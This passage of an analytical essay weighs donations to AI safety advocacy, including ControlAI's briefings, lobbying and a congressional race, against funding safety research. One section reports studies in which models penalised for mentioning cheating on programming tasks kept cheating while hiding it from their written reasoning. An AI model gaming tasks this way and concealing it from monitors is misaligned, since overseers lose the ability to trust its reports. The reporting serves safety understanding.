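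The authors replied that two of them had guessed independently and both arrived near 10% and 30%. One had started by giving each barrier a probability but stopped, worried that adding more barriers can push any estimate arbitrarily low. The exercise still lowered that author's final guess somewhat. The authors also changed the title.

The worry about long lists of barriers is reasonable, but leaving out a necessary step makes an estimate too high. Agreement between two colleagues with the same information and hopes is also weak evidence. Donors can mainly use the 10% to judge how confident ControlAI's leaders are.

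### From salaries to briefings

ControlAI's record is a better guide to the early steps of its plan than to the later ones. With $50 million a year, it would hire about 18 advocates to brief members of Congress, and it thinks they could meet every member within three to six months. It reports that about one staff member had briefed 18 members and more than 90 congressional offices in the previous five months.

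A later assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), attributes the same briefings to about 1.2 staff over nine months. Its writers disclose, as a conflict of interest, that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the group's speed.

At the five-month pace, 18 advocates would need about eight months to meet all 535 members in person, and at the nine-month pace about 18 months. ControlAI expects new hires to do at least as well as the first ones because they inherit better materials and a list of supporters. But the first 18 members were probably among the easiest to reach. Meeting with staff is much more realistic, since even at the slower pace the team could brief every office in under four months.

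ControlAI's accounts of this work give staff numbers rather than spending, so a cost per briefing requires an assumption. Suppose a year of one person's work costs $200,000, including overhead:

| Country | Staff-years | Result | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nine-month count | 0.9 | 90 offices, including 18 members | $2,000 per office, or $10,000 per member |
| Canada | 0.75 | 100 lawmakers | $1,500 per lawmaker |
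| United Kingdom | 4 | 160 meetings, 125 signatures | $5,000 per meeting, or $6,400 per signature |

The two US costs are alternatives, since each includes all the staff time but counts only one result. Under the five-month count, both would fall by more than half.

These figures leave out managers and everyone else who supports the advocates. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US offices briefed by March 2026. Fifteen people working all 15 months would have cost $3.75 million, or about $10,000 per briefing. By the same method, the 406 meetings held by the now-closed Center for AI Policy also cost about $10,000 each. Both figures are probably too high, because neither group had its maximum staff throughout, and ControlAI's employees also ran a public campaign. Still, the center seems to have paid about as much per meeting as ControlAI, which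 now hopes to spend $50 million a year.

Eighteen advocates to give briefings would cost $3.6 million at $200,000 each, or 7% of the budget. The donor with $100,000 could pay for half a year of one advocate's work, enough to brief about 50 congressional offices at the slower pace.

### What a signature is worth

ControlAI has its longest record in the United Kingdom. More than 110 lawmakers had signed its statement by January 2026, and 125 had signed by early May, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing.

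That conversion rate would produce about 78 signatures from 160 meetings. The other 47 or so apparently came from lawmakers who already agreed or who signed without a meeting. Lawmakers who accept an invitation from an unfamiliar group are also likely to be more open-minded than those who ignore it. The rate will probably fall as ControlAI approaches the rest of Parliament.

The statement mentions the risk of extinction and says superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, but it only asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, so its signatories have not endorsed a ban. lgonza classes this as a demanding request, but it is much easier for a member of the governing party to ask the government to keep a promise than to ask it to outlaw a technology.

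lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gained about 31 signatures per year of lobbying work. Using the same table, Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained between 22 and 45. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign gained only 6 to 12, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, the world's first binding national climate law. Zero Hour has almost twice as many supporters as ControlAI and isn't among the campaigns that lgonza credits with changing the law. Signatures per staff member are therefore a poor predictor of legislation, at least in this small group. As lgonza acknowledges, the campaigns that did change the law also built a large grassroots following.

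ControlAI can point to results beyond signatures. In the UK, lawmakers it had briefed have made 21 public declarations about extinction risk or superintelligence. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience prompted several parliamentary hearings.

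Sobel's amendment suggests a different way to value briefings. One participant in the debate about Alex Bores and Scott Wiener argued that the first legislator who really understands AI risk is worth far more than later ones, because that legislator can introduce bills. If so, most of the value of 160 meetings may come from one or two people, and donors should ask how many sponsors a group has found before asking how many signatures it has collected.

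A backbencher's amendment is still far from a treaty. Miotti and colleagues note that executive branches conduct international negotiations, but lgonza found only about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a UK minister, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry. Where ControlAI lobbies also matters. A critic of the funding case argued that at least 90% of ControlAI's growth should be in the United States, because a ban without American leadership was so unlikely. ControlAI replied that a few highly motivated smaller powers could start the process.

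| Step | Record so far | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to briefings | Hundreds of lawmakers in four countries | ControlAI's own counts, with disagreement about the time taken |
| Briefings to signatures | About 48.5% in the UK | Measured only among lawmakers who agreed to meet |
| Signatures to parliamentary action | Two debates and an amendment | Observed, but other causes may have contributed |
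| Parliamentary action to a national ban | Bills, but no law | Assumed |
| National bans to an enforced treaty | None | Assumed |

### The American ban bill

The campaign's goal has become much more prominent since the funding case appeared. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

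The US bill goes well beyond the statement that British lawmakers signed. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of disempowering humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. The regulator would be a Cabinet-level department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

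It's hard to say how much of this a donor to ControlAI can claim credit for. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages. But Sanders had already been calling for a pause on advanced AI, and he announced the bill on the day OpenAI released a powerful new model. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes lawmakers' recent concern to a series of cyber incidents. ControlAI may have made a ban easier to propose after those incidents, but without a record of who persuaded whom, its share of the credit could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite a lot.

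### Advertising and messages to lawmakers

The $50 million plan includes $16 million for advertising. Miotti and colleagues assume that YouTube ads cost about $9 per thousand views, within a range of $3 to $23. The $16 million would buy 5.3 billion views at the lowest price and 700 million at the highest.

They also assume people have to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. At $9 per thousand views, the money would buy nearly seven views for every US adult. At $23 it would buy fewer than three, so ControlAI would do better to target a small part of the population. Showing one person an ad ten times costs between 3 and 23 cents, which is cheap if the ads change anything. The authors believe returns continue after dozens of views but say no academic research supports this. Kalla and Broockman's experiments give some reason for hope because persuasion worked on ballot measures, though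 its effects faded.

Advertising can also recruit people to contact their lawmakers. ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers in April 2026, and about 2% of them acted on a typical request. It hopes to have two million subscribers within a year at the larger budget. At the same response rate, each request would then produce 40,000 actions, or about 92 per House district. ControlAI thinks it's safe to assume that the rate won't fall tenfold. If it did, there would be only about nine actions per district on average, although ControlAI plans to concentrate on a few states.

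If the $16 million brought in all 1.82 million new subscribers, each would cost about $9, and each message sent in response to a single request would cost $440. Monthly requests would reduce the cost per message to $37 over a year. In the UK, ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with roughly 5 to 10 signatures, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At $37 per email, a signature would cost $37,000 to $74,000, compared with $6,400 through briefings.

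Advertising is therefore a poor way to collect signatures. It could still be worthwhile if it makes lawmakers think that voters care, which the briefings can't do. This part of the plan has the least evidence behind it, and by the authors' figures it costs more than four times as much as briefing Congress.

### How often lobbying changes policy

To study ordinary lobbying campaigns, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington and followed each for four years. Policy had not changed on almost 70% of the issues after two years and on about 60% after four. Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* compares lobbyists to people swimming upstream.

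When policy did change, the change was usually large. This is mildly encouraging for groups that want a major AI law, because a campaign can go years without visible progress and still succeed. But most campaigns that fail look the same for the first few years, so early results are hard to interpret.

The better-funded side won only about half the time. Rich and poor groups often worked together, and when one side organized, its opponents usually did too, so only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. On those issues, resources seemed to help. Groups with a large advantage succeeded in six of seven cases when they defended existing policy and in five of twelve when they sought change.

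In a statistical model that accounted for other influences, advocates with strong resources had a 32% chance of changing policy within two years, compared with 17% for those with weak resources. The relationship disappeared after four years, and it may partly exist because donors prefer campaigns that already look promising. The president's position mattered more. When the administration defended existing policy, the predicted chance of change fell from 24% to 6%.

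Across the study's 98 issues, public prominence had almost no correlation with whether policy changed, a weaker link than ControlAI's plan would suggest. But only a handful of the issues were extremely prominent, and slightly more than half of those saw major change, so the study doesn't rule out that ControlAI's strategy would work if AI reached the very top of the agenda.

### Why tiny effects can pay

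Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to measure the effect of lobbying money directly. She identified 538 energy policies in bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and tracked each policy separately, because Congress often moves a clause from a failed bill into a successful one. Congress enacted 8.4% of the policies. Lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang inferred it with a model in which energy companies spend until they expect another dollar of lobbying to return less than a dollar.

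She found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Her results for a group that lobbies alone show how quickly returns fall and how much easier it is to block a policy than to pass one:

| Spending by a lone group | Increase if it supports the policy | Decrease if it opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
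| $3 million | 0.050 points | 1.19 points |

A supporter who spends $3 million pays an average of $60 million per point, while an opponent who spends the same amount pays about $2.5 million per point. These are best cases, in which the supporter starts with a policy that has no chance of passing and the opponent with one that is certain to pass. The estimate of the opponent's effect at this level of spending is also too uncertain to rule out zero, and Kang notes that the difference between supporters and opponents may disappear under another version of her model.

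Extending Kang's formula to $50 million, far more than energy groups spent on a typical policy, gives a supporter an increase of 0.11 points. That is about a ninetieth of the 10 points ControlAI expects from one year's budget. The two numbers describe different things. ControlAI would spend much of its money on advertising and in other countries, and it believes that extinction risk will attract much less opposition than an ordinary political issue. But it also needs several governments to agree to a treaty, while the companies Kang studied needed only one Congress to pass a clause. Donors who accept ControlAI's estimate have to believe that winning support for its cause is extraordinarily easy.

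Lobbying still paid very well for the energy companies. Kang estimates average returns of 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much to them. In a shorter article, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang (2015) notes that oil companies spent $160 million while the policies at stake were worth over $400 billion to them. On average, the coal group spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and a policy was worth $802 million to it. Raising the chance of winning that much by even 0.05 percentage points is worth $401,000.

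She cautions that her results come from one industry in one Congress and don't include any influence lobbyists had on which policies lawmakers proposed. This omission matters for groups like ControlAI, which mostly try to put a new subject on the agenda. Her model also leaves out environmental groups, which are the closest equivalent in her data to AI safety organizations.

### Claims of enormous returns

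Some studies report returns far above 150%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies gained more than $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits. That figure may be correct, but the researchers chose a tax break that Congress had already passed. An average return would have to include the companies that lobbied for tax breaks and got nothing, and subtract whatever the successful companies would have gained if only others had lobbied.

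Kang raises a similar objection to research on universities that lobby for *earmarks*, money that Congress sets aside for particular recipients. The researchers implicitly assumed that a university would get no earmarks without lobbying, and that universities don't compete with each other for them. Both assumptions can make lobbying look more profitable than it is.

*How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* examines how stock prices reacted when Congress tightened the rules on lobbying in 2007. Shares of companies that lobbied heavily fell by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, relative to what the market would predict. Investors apparently thought lobbying was valuable to these companies. We can't infer from this how often lobbyists change a law, since investors would react the same way to frequent small favors and to rare large ones.

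### Whether corporate results apply to public causes

For a donor who wants to reduce AI risk, the useful part of Kang's research is the change in a policy's chance of passing, not the percentage return to an oil company. If an AI law would benefit the whole world, raising its chance of passing by even 0.05 percentage points could be worth far more than $3 million. This doesn't favor lobbying over research, because a research breakthrough could also benefit the whole world, so even a small chance of one could be just as valuable.

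A public interest group may get more influence per dollar than a company does. Because nobody profits from lobbying for the general public, public causes often have too few advocates, and Kang's results suggest that the earliest spending has the most effect. Lawmakers may also trust a group more if it has nothing to sell. In Baumgartner's study, businesses outspent citizen groups about five to one but won only nine of the 16 issues on which they faced coalitions of citizen groups and unions or professional associations.

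Companies have advantages that advocacy money doesn't easily buy, such as factories and jobs in a lawmaker's district. They also tend to fight hardest when they have something to lose. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying on the 2009 US climate bill was significantly more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money than from those that expected to gain. The largest technology companies would expect to lose money from a ban on superintelligence.

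The most useful lesson for donors from this research may be to prefer small requests. Of the 440 energy bills that failed in Kang's study, 87 contained policies that Congress later enacted in another bill. An AI safety group could attach protections for whistleblowers or an emergency shutdown power to a larger bill that is likely to pass. ControlAI is trying this with its British amendment, but nobody could attach a worldwide ban to a cybersecurity bill. If Kang is right that opponents have an advantage, money may also achieve more by defending an existing AI safety law than by promoting a new one.

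Even then, lobbying may not be the best political use of the money. Zach Stein-Perlman, the adviser on political gifts, wrote in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* in October 2025 that some donations to politicians and PACs seemed five times as good as the best lobbying groups. He gave no calculation. He also wrote before the Bores race became so expensive, which should make donors less confident that elections still have such a large advantage.

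## What a dollar buys in research

A research grant lowers risk only if the money pays researchers, they find something useful, a company or government adopts it, and its adoption makes a catastrophe less likely. Funders publish good figures for the first step and a few for the second. Nobody in this dispute has published an estimate of what it costs to get a safety method adopted or how many research dollars it takes to lower existential risk by a basis point.

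### Researchers, training and compute

MATS, the training fellowship, put the cost of one more fellow in its 2026 programs at $40,800. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a fellow gets twelve weeks with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing power to run experiments, housing, meals and a research manager for that money. A full year at this rate would cost $177,000, close to the $200,000 assumed earlier for a lobbyist. The donor with $100,000 could buy about two and a half fellowship places or half a year of lobbying.

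Compute is quickly becoming the larger expense. For early 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for compute in technical fields. If other costs, including housing, stay the same as before, a technical fellow who uses the whole compute budget costs about $76,000 for twelve weeks, or $330,000 a year. Compute accounts for more than 90% of the increase over the previous cost.

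The leading companies spend more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an outside group does unless it gets free credits. At that rate, $100,000 would cover one researcher's use for about 42 working days.

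| What the money buys | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A twelve-week MATS place | $40,800 | MATS's figure for 2026 |
| A year of work at that rate | $177,000 | Calculated from the line above |
| A year with the full 2027 compute budget | $330,000 | Calculated, other costs unchanged |
| A year of agent use by one OpenAI researcher | $600,000 | October 2026 median, at list prices |
| One additional AI governance career | $500,000 to $1 million | Neyman's guess |

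About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, which suggests a cost of $51,000 per recruit. But people who apply to MATS usually want such a career already, and many would have entered the field anyway. Neyman assumed that only a low two-digit percentage of fellows in AI governance programs owe their careers to the program, and estimated that each additional career costs $500,000 to $1 million, which he called a wild guess. If 10% of MATS fellows owe their careers to MATS, each additional career costs $408,000, a little below his range.

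Neyman was thinking mostly of people who go on to work in the federal government, for instance as congressional staff, so his guess is a better guide to the cost of putting informed people in government than to the cost of research.

### Papers and what they are worth

By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers with a total of more than 7,400 citations. At $40,800 per fellow, that is about $120,000 per paper and $2,500 per citation. These figures are rough because mentors paid by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations did part of the work, and the first fellowship places probably cost less.

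An average price per paper doesn't help a donor much, because most papers change nothing at any AI company, while one good paper might change how all of them train their models. Neyman could use past vote counts to estimate how often an election is close, but nobody keeps a similar record of safety methods that companies nearly adopted. Grantmakers may have private estimates. Coefficient Giving mentions a minimum return that grants must meet, but gives no number.

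### Strong proposals without funding

The best public count of unfunded research comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round. AISI asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. The other 41 had already passed a check on relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team. Since the fund had £27 million, the average grant was at most £450,000, and funding the other 41 at that size would have cost at most about £18.5 million. In a separate round, for protecting infrastructure and social systems where AI is being deployed, AISI shortlisted 82 proposals and funded 20.

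Being shortlisted doesn't prove that a proposal deserved funding, and other funders may have paid for some of the rest. But there are signs of the same shortage elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond the $34.92 million that its funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was expected to give in that round, so the fund's advisers liked more projects than that money would cover.

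A Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the organization expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year but had too few people to vet them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, money that would otherwise usually go unspent for another year. FAR.AI, which distributes a $12 million grant from the same funder, considers only researchers nominated by experts because, according to its *Grantmaking* page, it has limited capacity to evaluate applications.

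A commenter who had sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found the claim puzzling, since MATS, Palisade, Tarbell and the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research could all use more money right away. The staff member gave four reasons why a good group can still be short:

- It wants money from other sources so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's minimum return.
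- Its needs have grown since the last grant.
- Its renewal is waiting in a queue.

A donor should try to find out which reason applies, because each implies a different replacement share. A gift to a group in the queue mostly lets work start a few months earlier, because the money would have arrived anyway. A gift to a group below the minimum return is fully additional, but it supports work that the best-informed funder has judged to be weaker. Money that makes a group less dependent on one funder may be worth more than its face value, especially if the group evaluates companies or criticizes policy.

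In 2026, then, research had both unfunded proposals and unspent money, but too few people to match them. This is a good reason for someone who knows a technical subfield well to give to research, since she can judge projects that nobody at a large foundation has had time to read. It is a much weaker reason for a donor who would have to rely on the same overworked grantmakers.

### Whether large funders have taken the best projects

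When Neyman compared the Bores campaign with technical research, one of his two arguments was that billionaires had already paid for most of the best research. Their budgets have grown a great deal since. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives best guesses of what funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. For the nine funders with figures for both years, the total rises from about $540 million to $1.8 billion. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and some goes to policy.

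If research kept its share of funding, the inverse rule of thumb implies that its next dollar now does less than a third as much good as in 2025. But if advocacy also kept its share, the value of its next dollar fell by the same proportion, so the comparison changes only if one side grows faster. One of the largest new funders, the OpenAI Foundation, favors research. This nonprofit owns a large stake in OpenAI and expected to give $250 million in 2026. Its priorities include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, and it seems very unlikely to pay for lobbying to restrict OpenAI.

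Dickens gives a related reason to leave technical research to others: several funders, including AISI and Coefficient Giving, had invited proposals on neglected technical questions, so an outsider was unlikely to find something they had missed. This argument was more convincing in 2025. Coefficient Giving has since closed one of its open calls so that its staff can spend more time starting new organizations. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026. An unknown researcher with a good idea may have fewer places to apply, even though funders have far more money.

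Neyman also argued that politics can pay for research. Members of Congress can sometimes get an item into a huge spending bill, and he guessed that electing Bores would add an average of $50 million a year to technical research on existential risk. At his launch-day price of $85,000 per percentage point of Bores's chance of winning, the equivalent of a whole seat costs $8.5 million, so each political dollar would produce about six dollars of research a year. He expected the government's grants to be worse than the field's own, though still pretty good. The $50 million looks optimistic, since it amounts to a 5% chance every year that one new member out of 435 secures $1 billion for AI safety.

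### How donated research displaces company spending

AI companies already pay for safety research that protects their brands and keeps their models from causing harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation. In a simple economic model, a company adds to its safety budget until the last dollar earns as much as a dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose that budget is $100 million. If donors then pay for $1 million of research that the company would have done itself, the company can cut its own safety spending to $99 million. Total safety spending is still $100 million, and the company has another $1 million for building more powerful AI.

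Most donated research isn't a perfect substitute for a company's own. If a donated dollar is worth only 40 cents to the company, the company cuts its own budget by 40 cents and total research spending rises by 60 cents. In the formula for valuing a gift, the share that others would not have replaced is 60%.

The model probably overstates displacement. Companies don't know the return on their last safety dollar with any precision, and a team that can't fill its open positions won't shrink because a nonprofit publishes a useful paper. Outside research can also make companies spend more on safety. For example, a public test that ranks models by how often they deceive users gives every company a reason to improve its score.

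There is little direct evidence either way. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which funds work in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. Much of that work has no obvious use in next year's products, so OpenAI evidently supports some research beyond what the model predicts. But £5.6 million is a small sum for OpenAI, and buying goodwill from a government is also a commercial benefit.

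A more radical version of the argument extends it to governments. It holds that visible AI failures make both companies and governments more careful, and that they relax once their extra care has prevented further failures. On this view, donated work that makes today's models better behaved might even do harm, because it prevents an alarming incident that would have led to a law.

This takes the reasoning too far, because it assumes that the next incident will be frightening enough to change policy, small enough to survive, and followed by a good law instead of one written in panic. It also doesn't apply to research that has no effect on near-term incidents, such as work on verifying that countries are complying with a treaty.

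### Research that companies would not fund

Funding research that companies would never do avoids displacement, but a company usually avoids such research for the same reason it would avoid using the results. Suppose a nonprofit develops a test that takes three months before each release. No company would have paid to develop it, so the funding displaces nothing, but no company will want to run it either. If the test took an afternoon and also found bugs, companies would adopt it immediately, but they might well have invented it themselves.

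| Type of research | Would companies pay for it? | Would they use it without a law? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping current models from cheating on tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Methods that add months or large costs | Rarely | Rarely |
| Shared tests and basic theory | Too little, since rivals benefit too | Often |
| Independent checks on a company's claims | Partly, and on their own terms | Partly |
| Ways to verify an international agreement | Rarely | Governments would be the users |

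The table reflects judgment, and particular projects will differ. It suggests that research donors have the best chance of making a difference by funding shared tests and basic theory, because a single company gains too little from this work to pay its full cost but has no reason to reject the results.

Independent checks are another good candidate for funding because a company can't produce them alone, however much it spends, though they do need its cooperation. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. If advocacy led to a law requiring fuller access, the same research would be more valuable.

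### A safety finding that Google follows voluntarily

Modern AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehavior. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalized a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. The researchers advised developers not to put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. Soon afterward, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution discussed the advice with a technical lead of Google's Gemini models in the episode *Scaling "Thinking"*.

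By October 2026 Google was following the same rule, though no law required it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and illustrates why with a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

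This is a good example of a rival using a safety finding within about a year and a half. Google may have reached the same conclusion independently, but either way it didn't need a statute. The rule is unusually easy to follow, since a company only has to leave out a penalty, so we can't infer from this example whether Google would adopt a method that delayed a release by three months.

This example is weaker for donors because OpenAI made the discovery and paid for it. The research that companies adopt most readily is often research they would do anyway, as the displacement model predicts. Companies can also break a voluntary rule by accident. Google disclosed its mistake, but a less forthcoming company could probably have kept quiet.

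The rule may not be enough either. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### The case for funding research

One of the best reasons to fund research is that a law can't require a company to measure something nobody knows how to measure. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred companies from releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A regulator can enforce this only with tests that show whether a model poses such a risk. Dickens himself would like a rule that stops companies from training larger models when a particular warning sign appears, but somebody has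 to work out what that sign is.

Research also has no organized opponents of the kind political advocacy faces, such as Leading the Future, which spent $8 million against Alex Bores. A published method, such as a technique for finding out what happens inside a model, can spread to companies in China and other countries that American law can't reach, and a new Congress can't repeal it.

Even a complete political victory would not solve the technical problem. Unless a ban on superintelligence lasts forever, it only gives researchers time to learn how to build it safely. One reader of Green-Lowe's series observed that many people think solving alignment at a low cost is a more plausible bet than out-lobbying an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars. They argue that companies would adopt the solution because they, too, have no future if everyone is dead. The reader didn't find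 this argument conclusive and thought donors should fund both approaches.

Dickens thinks both routes are unlikely to work but is more optimistic about politics. He argues that the field knows enough about alignment to say that it is nowhere near solved, whereas California's SB 1047 failed only because the governor vetoed it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a state law requiring companies to take precautions would be a much smaller achievement than solving alignment. It would be fairer to compare SB 1047 with a modest technical advance that several companies adopt, and the Google case suggests that this happens fairly often.

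Mistakes in research also usually do less damage. If a grant produces nothing, the donor loses only the money, while a clumsy campaign can make enemies for a whole movement. There are exceptions, since work that makes models easier to control can also make them easier to sell, and one critic of Coefficient Giving called its early grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. But a bad research project seldom makes the next one harder, so donors have more freedom to take risks on unproven people.

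### Short timelines

Research takes time to pay off, and there may not be much time left. The summary of Dickens's report says much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) is more than 15 years away. It cites forecasts that give a 25% to 75% chance of such AI within five to ten years. Dickens writes that a field of AI policy would ideally have 10 to 20 years to reach a consensus before anyone lobbied for it.

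Timing can strongly affect the comparison. Suppose a research program takes five years to go from first grant to adoption, a bill takes two years to become effective law, and both are worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If the chance of arrival is 10% each year, the research has a 59% chance of being in time (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and the bill has an 81% chance (0.9<sup>2</sup>), so the bill is 1.4 times as likely to be in time. If the chance of arrival is 30% each year, the figures are 17% and 49%, and the bill is 2.9 times as likely to be in time.

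But these lags are invented, and advocacy isn't always faster. On 60% of the issues in Baumgartner's lobbying study, policy had not changed after four years. Dickens points out that SB 53, the AI law that California did pass, won't be fully in effect until 2030. A company, by contrast, can change its training methods a few weeks after reading a paper. Short timelines favor whatever works quickly, so they are a better argument against training new researchers or founding an academic field than against research on models that companies are about to release.

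### Research by AI agents

AI agents may soon close much of the speed gap between research and advocacy. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI's researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervised it.

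AI agents can shorten a safety project from years to months, but they can't make a Senate committee meet sooner. If they cut the five-year research program in the example to two years, the bill loses its whole timing advantage. Agents also speed up the development of more capable AI, though, so the deadline may move closer too.

In the weighted model from the beginning, where benefit = *R*<sup>a</sup> × *A*<sup>b</sup>, cheaper research doesn't change how the budget should be split between research and advocacy. If agents halve the cost of research, each dollar buys twice as much of it, but the field also has twice as much already, so another unit adds less. The two effects cancel, and the best share of the budget for research stays at a/(a + b).

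Free research from companies changes how donors should split their money. Suppose research and advocacy have equal weight and donors have ten units of money. If companies contribute nothing, donors should give five units to each. If companies supply six units of equally useful research, donors should give two units to research and eight to advocacy, for a total of eight units of each. Companies with thousands of agents could soon supply far more research than that, at least on questions they want answered, but it is less certain that they will. Cheng noticed in November 2026 that Anthropic's public list of high-priority safety goals had none for alignment, although the company does alignment research.

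Agents also change which research is scarce. OpenAI's researchers complain about poor research judgment and "AI slop", and the company's recent mathematical work shows how much checking many results can require. A day after publishing a large set of AI-written manuscripts in October, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An error in a safety method may be much harder to spot than a wrong sign, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason not to search thoroughly. Donors who expect companies' agents to do most of the alignment research could therefore pay outsiders to check it and cover the compute needed to repeat the experiments.

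## Putting the estimates on one scale

The estimates so far give the cost of politics in dollars per percentage point of winning chance or per briefing, and the cost of research in dollars per fellow or per paper. Converting them all to dollars per basis point of existential risk requires, for each option, at least one guess that nobody can check yet.

### A seat in Congress

Neyman guessed that electing Alex Bores would lower existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or two basis points. He got there in four steps:

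- Existential risk is about 5 percentage points lower if the US government makes generally wise decisions about AI than if it makes generally unwise ones. That is 500 basis points.
- Congress accounts for about 10% of the government's influence, or 50 basis points.
- Bores would make Congress about 2% better on AI, which is worth one basis point.
- About half of his impact would come through other routes, such as a cabinet post, so the total doubles to two.

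Neyman estimated that $85,000 bought one percentage point of winning chance on launch day, so an expected win cost $8.5 million. If a win is worth two basis points, each basis point cost $4.25 million. Under the same assumption, Dickens's wider 50% interval for the cost of a percentage point gives a range of $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point.

The 2% looks like the weakest input. An equal share for each of the 535 members of Congress would be 0.19%. Neyman credited Bores with more than ten times that because Bores might be the only member who made AI safety a priority. This was easier to believe in October 2025 than it is now that Scott Wiener has won a seat and Sanders and Casar are sponsoring a ban on superintelligence.

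The doubling holds up better. Neyman estimated that if Bores reached the House, he would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of getting a cabinet-level job, 2% of becoming governor and 0.2% of becoming president. These add up to about 10%, so each job would have to be worth ten basis points on average for the later jobs to add one basis point. Ten basis points is 2% of the gap between wise and unwise government, which doesn't seem crazy for a cabinet secretary. But these jobs would come years later, so a donor who expects transformative AI before 2030 should drop most of the doubling, which brings the price close to $8.5 million.

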